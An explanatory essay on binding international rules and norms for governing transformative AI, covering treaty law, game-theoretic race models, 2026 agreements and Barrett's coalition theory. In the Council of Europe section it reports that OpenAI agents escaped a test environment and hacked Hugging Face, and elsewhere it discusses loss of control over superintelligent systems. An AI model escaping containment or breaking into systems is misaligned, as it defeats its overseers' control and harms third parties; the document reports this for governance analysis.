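# Binding international rules and norms for governing transformative AI

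## What binding rules and norms are, and when each can hold

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the agreements, standards and shared expectations through which states try to steer how governments and companies build and use AI. The hardest part concerns transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, including AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The term overlaps with frontier AI, which means the most capable models at a given time, and superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

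States have discussed transformative AI at length but have so far committed themselves to little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, noted that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Suppose instead that the United States and China, which lead AI development, each promised that no laboratory on their territory would train a model above an agreed level of capability until outside testers had cleared it. If one of them thought a year later that it was falling behind, what would make it keep the promise?

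Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. International organisations can also be parties to treaties. Guzman and Meyer (2010) pointed out in *International Soft Law* that this definition is circular, because treaties are themselves part of international law. In practice this causes few problems, because an agreement is a treaty if the states that made it intended it to be legally binding, and states usually make their intention plain. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) give the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a European security accord, as the best-known case of states refusing to give an agreement legal force. The parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations.

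Soft law consists of declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct without being legally binding. Some lawyers deny that it should be called law at all, while Guzman and Meyer see a continuum in which commitments weaken gradually from full treaties to merely political positions.

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave, which makes it more than a habit. If every leading AI company published its safety tests because customers liked to read them, publishing would be a habit. It would become a norm once a company that stopped had to explain itself to the others. Norms can underlie a treaty or soft law, and they can also exist without any document.

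### Three meanings of "binding"

People who call for "binding" rules on AI can mean at least three things by the word, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

People who call a rule binding may mean that it creates a legal obligation. The governing principle is *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), under which a state may not drop a commitment because its preferences have changed, or use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A state is responsible for a breach even if nobody can show that it meant to break the rule, and it owes reparation if the breach causes injury. According to Abbott and colleagues, governments that dispute a legal rule have to argue over its text, its exceptions and the facts of the case, and can no longer argue purely from interests and power. However, legal obligation does not itself provide anyone to compel governments to comply.

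Or they may mean that someone checks compliance and that violations have consequences. Inspectors, tribunals and agreed sanctions count, but so do cruder responses. Guzman and Meyer sort the consequences of breaking an international promise into reputation (other states trust the violator less), retaliation (they punish it) and reciprocity (they stop keeping their own side of the bargain). Other states can respond in any of these ways without a treaty.

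In the remaining sense, which is psychological and social, a rule binds when those subject to it feel that they have to follow it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of murder, which most people would not commit even if it were legal. Scholars of norms call this internalisation, meaning that actors follow a norm without weighing costs and benefits. The question for AI is whether governments and companies could ever internalise a norm against some kinds of development.

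Some treaties are legally binding but barely binding in the other senses. According to Abbott and colleagues, governments sometimes sign what lawyers call political treaties, which bind them formally but which they expect nobody to observe once interests or circumstances change. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was less cynical but nearly as weak. It placed real treaty obligations on its parties, but most of them were in general or hortatory language, and no independent institution had the authority to apply them.

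The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, is the opposite case. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that it would not seek ratification either. Both sides still kept to the treaty's limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. The United States had disowned any legal duty to comply, but each side still had a reason to, because breaking the limits would free the other to break them too.

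The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when it was adopted. Its drafters made it expressly aspirational and not very precise, and gave it only weak institutions. Any influence it had at first must have come from the belief that governments ought to treat people as it described, a belief that many governments plainly did not share. States later based binding covenants on it, and it influenced customary law and several national constitutions.

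Rules also differ in precision, and even a binding one can be vague. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Abbott and colleagues observe that many treaty provisions are so general that no one can meaningfully assess whether a state has complied. A treaty that required states to develop AI "responsibly" would have the same problem.

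### Compliance and effectiveness

If a country with no company capable of training a frontier model signs an agreement never to train one, it will comply fully, but the agreement will have changed nothing.

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the rule causes. Measuring effectiveness requires comparing what a state did with what it would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe directly. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that compliance and effectiveness can occur in any combination of high and low, and that one is often high while the other is low.

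Sceptics of international law worry most about high compliance with low effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, total catch quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and Raustiala counts the effect as almost nil. Actual compliance may have been lower than reported, since later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union falsified its catch data. Russia's position under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, was similar. The protocol measured emission cuts against 1990 levels, and by the time Russia ratified it, the collapse of the Soviet economy had already caused huge reductions unrelated to the treaty. Critics call such commitments shallow because the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it, is close to zero.

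A rule can also have an effect while it is being broken. Los Angeles has struggled for decades to meet US Clean Air Act limits. In some years in the late 1980s, it exceeded the federal ozone limit on about 180 days; the estimate for 1999 was under sixty. The city's air got much better even though it was in breach throughout. Raustiala acknowledges that other causes may have contributed, but few would say the law did nothing.

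His most instructive example is Montana's replacement of its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, which suggests that informal norms, along with habit and the state of the roads, had been the main limits on their speed. But the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. The law had been restraining a small minority whom the norm did not reach. Such a minority is tolerable on a highway, but if a single developer might use a technology to do very great harm, it could be the whole problem, and average compliance would be a poor guide to safety.

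### Three strategic situations

Whether a promise needs penalties behind it depends on what each side gains by breaking it. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrates this. In the model, two AI powers can each restrain their development or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each power, with higher numbers being better.

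| What the two powers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races, the other restrains | racer 4, restrainer 0 | racer 2, restrainer 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Exchanging promises doesn't change these numbers, and each side can see that the other would gain by breaking its promise.

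Penalties change the payoffs. If racing carries an expected penalty of more than 1 point, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But if inspectors catch only one violation in four, the actual penalty has to exceed 4 points, which is as much as the lone racer stood to win. Weaker detection therefore requires harsher penalties, and states may not believe a threat to impose very severe ones.

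The penalty for cheating can come from the other state instead of a court. When two states face the same choice every year, each can threaten to stop restraining itself if the other does. A state that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 every year after, instead of 3 every year for complying, so it does at least as well by complying if each year counts for at least a third as much as the one before. Guzman and Meyer credit this mechanism with the success of the Boundary Waters Treaty between the United States and Canada, which had lasted a century when they wrote, because each side knew that its own refusal to comply would set off the other's. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it out of its own interest, without an outside authority. This works only if there is a next year and the cheated side can still respond.

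Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, on the ground that racing alone still risks catastrophe. How bad would the catastrophe have to be? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of a moratorium on superintelligence, assume from surveys of AI researchers that racing carries a 15% risk of it. A lone racer then has an 85% chance of the prize of 4, worth 3.4 on average, and a 15% chance of disaster. If disaster counts as anything worse than about −2.7, the racer's average falls below the 3 that mutual restraint pays. At about −9.3 it falls to 2, the figure in the table. (The same danger would lower the other payoffs wherever anybody races, but if a second racer adds nothing to the risk, the better reply to each move stays the same.)

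The result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each power prefers to restrain if the other restrains, since 3 beats 2, and to race if the other races, since 1 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each power expects of the other. With these payoffs, a power should restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

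Here each side needs assurance, through evidence, open conduct or some other means, that the other has really stopped. The confidence required can be high. If restraining alone left a power badly exposed, with a payoff of −5 instead of 0, it would want to be about 86% sure that its rival would restrain itself before holding back. A state could sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because it was only 80% sure. Analysts disagree about which of these games the AI race is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon framed it as *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma.

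Some problems are much easier. Suppose the two powers want to exchange reports of AI accidents and need a common format. If both use the same one, each gains 2; if they use different ones, the reports are useless and each gets 0. This is a coordination game. Each side may prefer its own format, and they may haggle for months, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by departing from it, so a published convention is enough. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a non-binding agreement by which 27 maritime authorities harmonised their ship inspections. They caution that states cannot always tell which game they are in, or whether it will change, and may want a treaty as insurance even where a convention would do. Even after the two powers agree on a format for accident reports, for example, honest reporting is not a coordination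 game, because a state gains something by keeping quiet about an embarrassing accident.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, represents capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. A single AI agreement could contain all three problems, so its clauses might need quite different kinds of support.

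### What makes AI a hard case

Several features of AI complicate these simple pictures. The leading developers are few and concentrated in a small number of countries, which should make bargaining easier. But almost all of them are companies. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that a state promising restraint would have to get private laboratories to comply, and that these are driven mainly by commercial motives.

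Those companies and their governments may gain a great deal by breaking a rule or norm that others follow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a belief that the first country to build AI matching the best humans at most cognitive tasks could attain global dominance. This belief can drive a race even if it is false.

AI also changes quickly compared with diplomacy, so negotiators could finish carefully written rules for systems that are no longer being built. More than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions of supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Baker takes as a sign of how long talks on this scale can last. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological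 progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a harm that would affect both the developer and its rival, and that neither could undo. Reciprocity kept the Boundary Waters Treaty going because a cheated party could always respond the following year. A cheated party might have no such chance after a loss of control, or after its rival had gained a decisive lead.

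## What has been agreed about advanced AI so far

By early December 2026, governments and AI companies had produced at least half a dozen arrangements on advanced AI, most of them since September. One is a treaty that has not yet entered into force. The others are declarations, a scientific panel, summit talks that the two sides describe differently, and companies' announcements about themselves. The arrangements differ a good deal in who has joined, what their terms require, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who ignore them.

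### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). In September 2024 it opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Member states drafted the treaty with participation from non-member governments, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel (Council of Europe, 2024).

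It mostly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures for ends such as transparency, accountability for harm, equality or privacy. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough to contest a decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Parties also need measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use.

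The treaty's obligations use "shall", about the strongest verb available to treaty drafters, but the surrounding wording weakens them. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already suffice need not change anything. On reliability, parties take measures "as appropriate", which "could include" quality and security requirements. The clause closest to the worries about transformative AI requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that does this and decides against a ban has fully complied. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert quoted by SecurityWeek, found the principles so broad and full of caveats that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

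For transformative AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its duties. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

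The convention contains nothing like the imagined promise that no laboratory would train a model above an agreed level until outside testers had cleared it. A state that trained such a model in secret could probably invoke the research exemption, the security exemption or both. The proviso about testing might bring some cases within the convention. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. A lawyer could argue that such tests endanger people's privacy and so fall within the convention, but it provides no court to hear the argument.

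Parties to the convention mostly monitor their own compliance. Each appoints its own overseers, who must be independent and have adequate powers and resources. Each also reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations. Parties try to settle disagreements about what the convention requires through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Breaching the convention would violate international law, but the convention gives no outside body the authority to inspect a laboratory or penalise a government.

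The convention does not bind anyone yet. It can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it (formally consented to be bound) and at least three more months have passed. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, made by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. Even if all four arrived before the New Year, the convention could not enter into force until April 2027.

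The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. China cannot sign because it took no part in the drafting. After the treaty enters into force, the Council could invite China to join only if every party agreed.

The EU's ratification illustrates the difference between compliance and effectiveness. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024 anyway. On that point the depth of cooperation looks close to zero. The treaty might still constrain the EU later, because an EU that wanted to weaken the AI Act would have to show that the weakened act still met the convention, or else withdraw from the convention.

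### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 to which every government has access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a forum to discuss it. A United Nations timeline traces their mandate to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both agreed in 2024. The General Assembly's resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters and says the panel's reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

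The panel nevertheless warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, which covers AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The Straits Times reports that the panel called for new safeguards, saying the current ones are "unravelling". A few days earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel. They may decline, since the panel cannot compel companies to give it information.

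The panel could change what governments do even without authority. If the US and Chinese governments both came to trust its account of the risk, their prisoner's dilemma might become an assurance game without any new penalty. Guterres's welcome is not evidence that either government trusts that account.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On the day the panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, in which the leaders make three requests:

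- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

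The leaders use the word "mandatory" in the first request, but they address that request to companies, which cannot oblige one another to do anything. The governments behind the Call could have promised to require testing in their own countries, but the text contains no such promise.

The third request is a long way from an institution. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous for now, because the nuclear agency has a statute and inspectors, whereas the Call creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Even if states built the institution as the leaders describe it, crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting,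 and what that meeting could order is still undecided.

Leaders of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, endorsed the Call at launch. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The list stayed open, and by the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number at 21.

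Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders are focusing on the wrong problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

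He has a point about time, and his plan doesn't need China's consent. But it depends on two governments being willing to punish their most valuable companies while a rival's companies go unpunished, which is what makes states hesitate in a race. The plan also wouldn't restrain a government that built dangerous systems itself.

France produced its own text seven weeks later, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), at a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November, which many participants joined by video. Both governments and companies signed it, committing to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation", beginning with common methods for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies also agreed to permit some independent testing, give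 early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong.

These commitments are more concrete than anything in the Call for Control, and a company that refused to shut down an out-of-control system would visibly have broken its word. Less dramatic cases are harder to judge, because it is unclear how much independent testing counts as "some" or at what point a system has gone wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

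France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Accord is neither a contract nor the basis of an executive order, and it could not have been a treaty because the companies are not states.

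A former official who worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reads the pact closely in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee negotiates agreements with companies when foreign investment might threaten national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, so the committee's lawyers have practice in distinguishing commitments from aspirations.

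The Accord's central sentence fails their test because nobody can show that a company has broken it. Its signatories state that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A company that implemented no controls could still hold this belief, and "should" expresses an opinion about what would be good. An enforceable agreement would use "will" or "shall".

"Will" appears once, near the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This promise can be checked, and it addresses the easiest of the strategic problems, since agreeing on common standards is largely a coordination game. The signatories offered only a belief in response to the hard problem, which is whether a company will follow a burdensome standard when a competitor might not.

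Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Taken seriously, "morally binding" means that the Accord binds in the psychological and social sense. Some agreements do bind in this way, but a signature does not create that force. The same analyst objects that nothing in the document changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. A public promise to a president may have some reputational force, particularly for firms that want government contracts, but that force depends on others being able to recognise a breach, which the Accord's wording makes difficult.

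### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which lead AI development, are absent from both Calls and have instead talked to each other. The Straits Times reports that senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026, ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that month, and pledged further discussions on AI safety. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

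The incident channel may turn out to be the most useful item on this list. In an assurance game, each side needs to be confident that its rival will show restraint, and an unexplained event can destroy that confidence. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong, then without a channel Beijing would have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. A channel would let Washington offer an explanation quickly, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

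Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but the US and Chinese accounts of what they agreed differ. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The accounts are compatible, since human control could be one of the guardrails, but neither includes a commitment specific enough to violate.

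Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement issued after the talks.

This understanding is not a treaty and has no text. States have kept unwritten understandings before, but nobody outside the room knows what was agreed here. If an officer approves a list of targets in the morning and an AI system chooses among them all day, American and Chinese commanders could disagree in good faith about whether a human was involved in each decision. Each side could then conclude that the other had cheated.

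### What the companies announced on 30 November

Two leading companies took their own steps on the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

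Anthropic's six-week training delay is unusual because it is actual restraint with a specific date, but its effect is small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Part of its value may be as a signal to competitors, because a company that gives something up to slow down provides better evidence of its intentions than one that only recommends slowing. Six weeks is modest evidence, though, and Anthropic has not promised the delay to anyone who could enforce the date.

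OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). The limits would move over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one.

Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the actual next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. This measure is attractive for writing rules because it is a single number that an outside tester could compute from the model and an agreed body of text.

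Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that perplexity was the right measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, and it can become much better at them without predicting ordinary text any better. A laboratory could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models grew steadily more powerful. If Kaplan is right, laboratories could comply well with such a limit and it could still have very little effect, as happened with the whaling quotas.

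### Membership, obligation and checking

| Arrangement | Who is in | Firmest wording | Who checks | After a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention (not yet in force) | EU has ratified; 20 states, including the US, have only signed | "Shall adopt or maintain" measures | Each party's own overseers, plus reports to the other parties | Negotiation |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | No duties of restraint | No one | Not applicable |
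| Call for Control | 20 countries and the Commission president at launch | "Call for" | No one yet | No provision |
| White House Accord | US president and six companies | "Will meet regularly" | The companies | No legal penalty |
| US–China talks | Both governments | No public text of the reported military agreement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | "Commit" to a common framework | Some independent testing | Unclear |
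| Anthropic's delay | One company | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Reputation only |
| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody yet | Limits still to negotiate | Undecided | Undecided |

The strictest wording covers the subjects furthest from frontier development. The convention uses "shall" for matters such as privacy and complaints procedures, and it excludes defence and most research. The proposals that deal directly with how capable AI may become are coming from companies, and nobody is obliged to follow them. This is probably because states find it easier to accept strict wording once they have excluded whatever they might want to do later.

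This may be only a first step, since agreements often begin this way. The ozone convention of 1985 also contained almost no concrete obligations, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of ozone-depleting chemicals, followed about two and a half years later. The drafters of the AI convention likewise expected that further legal instruments might supplement it. But the ozone negotiators were already discussing particular chemicals, while AI negotiators have not yet settled what to limit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, and that deadline is about to pass.

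The idea of independent checking has wide support. The Call for Control asks for outside evaluators, the Accord's signatories support audits, and the companies in Paris agreed to some testing. But none of these arrangements lets an inspector enter a laboratory against its owner's wishes or sets an agreed threshold for an inspector to measure against. The lack of a threshold may be harder to fix, because a government can grant access by passing a law, but it cannot write a threshold into law until a good measure of dangerous capability exists.

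Membership splits along similar lines. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and no Chinese company signed either. Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had already endorsed the Call for Control at its launch, so the Paris Call added only France to the group asking for stronger oversight. The United States and China meet only in the UN bodies and in their own talks, and they have published no limit there on what their laboratories may build.

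## Treaties that leave out states that matter

International law obliges states to keep the treaties they join, but not to join any. The two countries that lead AI development stayed out of both Calls of 2026. Some of their reasons may be specific to those texts, but a government also has a more general reason to stay out of a treaty, even one it is glad to see in force, because it can benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself. This free riding can ruin an agreement even if all its members comply.

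### How many states join

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked how much an agreement can achieve when no third party can enforce it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) reduced the problem to a model with very little mathematics.

In a simple model with N identical states, each state gains b for every state that restrains itself, itself included, and loses c if it restrains itself. If b < c < Nb, no state restrains itself alone, even though all of them would be better off if they all did. When k states restrain themselves under a treaty, each member gets bk − c and each outsider gets bk, so outsiders always do better than members.

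States first decide whether to join. The members then jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider acts in its own interest, which means never restraining itself. Members will carry out the agreement only if bk is at least c, because otherwise it would leave them worse off. The smallest worthwhile coalition therefore has c/b members, rounded up to a whole number, and only a coalition of that size is stable. (Barrett requires a number strictly above c/b, which matters only if c/b is itself a whole number and the members would exactly break even.)

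An example with 20 states, c = 10 and b = 4 shows why. Here c/b is 2.5, so the stable coalition has three members, each of which gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would each get −2 by carrying on, so they would give up and everyone would get 0. Each member therefore prefers to stay. A fourth state would get 4 × 4 − 10 = 6 by joining, but it gets 12 by staying out and doing nothing, so it stays out, as do the other 16.

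If b is only 0.6, then c/b is about 16.7, so 17 states join. Sixteen would not be enough, since 16 × 0.6 is 9.6 and restraint costs 10. Every member therefore knows that the agreement would collapse if it left.

| | b = 4 | b = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that join, out of 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Payoff to each member | 2 | 0.2 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 12 | 10.2 |
| Total benefit won | 210 | 34 |
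| Total if all 20 joined | 1,400 | 40 |
| Share won | 15% | 85% |

The result is known as Barrett's paradox of cooperation. Participation is lowest where cooperation would achieve most, and nearly universal where there is little to gain. For decades, economists studied the sizes of stable agreements and the gains from them mainly through simulations. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, gave a full analytical proof. The proof does not establish whether governments behave as it assumes.

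The states can't hold a large agreement together by threatening to abandon it if anyone stays out. Suppose all 20 have joined in the case where b is 4, so that each gets 70, and then one leaves. The other 19 each get 0 if they carry out the threat and 66 if they keep restraining themselves. The leaver can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter it. With three members the same threat is believable, because the two left behind would do better by giving up. Barrett argues that states can always renegotiate, so they will not carry out a punishment that hurts the punishers badly enough.

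Barrett derives the small coalition even while assuming that every member complies, as if states had fully internalised the rule that agreements must be kept. Respect for law may therefore not be enough, since a state can stay outside the treaty without breaking the law. Barrett also argues that a treaty able to stop members from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But this assumes that all states can see what the others are doing. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model could do more damage than one that openly declined to sign.

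### How far the model fits AI

Barrett was thinking of problems like the ozone layer and the climate, where many countries contribute to the damage, but few states can build frontier AI. If only three could, and b and c stayed at 4 and 10, the stable coalition would include all of them, leaving none to free ride. Barrett also finds that two states can always sustain full cooperation in this kind of dilemma, which is encouraging if the United States and China are the only states involved.

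The United States and China may not be the only players for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. Restraint by the leaders therefore creates new players, which doesn't happen in the model.

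The model also assumes that each state's restraint does some good whatever the others do. This is true of pollution, where cutting emissions by a third is better than not cutting them at all. With superintelligence, one outsider might undo everyone's restraint, and then 19 restrained states out of 20 could be barely safer than none. In that case free riding is less attractive, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each state does best by joining if all the others join. Suppose each state gives up 10 by restraining itself, and gets 80 if all 20 do so and nothing otherwise. If the other 19 have joined, the last state to decide nets 70 by joining and 0 by staying out.

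Participation in an AI treaty is easier to secure only if every capable state believes in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is negligible believes it loses nothing by refusing to join, and its refusal destroys the benefit for everyone else. The most sceptical state then decides the outcome, whereas in Barrett's model one more free rider does little harm. A state that does believe in the danger could also pretend not to, and demand payment for joining.

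A state that stays out of a treaty may also gain an advantage over its members. Countries that refuse to cut emissions don't usually come to dominate the ones that do. But if a government thinks a rival outside an AI treaty could gain a decisive lead, restraint harms it more the longer the rival stays out, so c is not fixed.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of work on models of these agreements, in which typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. It reports a finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large coalitions can form when countries are unequal, as real ones are, but only by including members that contribute little to the common good, so emissions hardly fall. An AI treaty could likewise grow by adding countries with no frontier developers to restrain, so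 a long list of signatories would be poor evidence of success.

### Ways to draw states in

Many treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. In principle, this can remove free riding if states hold to the minimum. If the treaty with b = 4 required all 20 states, each would join because its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. But the requirement, like the threat to walk out, is not credible. If 19 states had ratified and one refused, the 19 would gain 66 each by lowering the minimum and going ahead.

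Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why states that expect to be tempted to free ride would accept a minimum participation clause. In their model, states both negotiate the minimum and decide whether to join, and the clause holds together a partial coalition. Barrett is more sceptical about what these clauses do in practice. Most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, which suggests that the clause usually helps states coordinate but does little to deter free riders.

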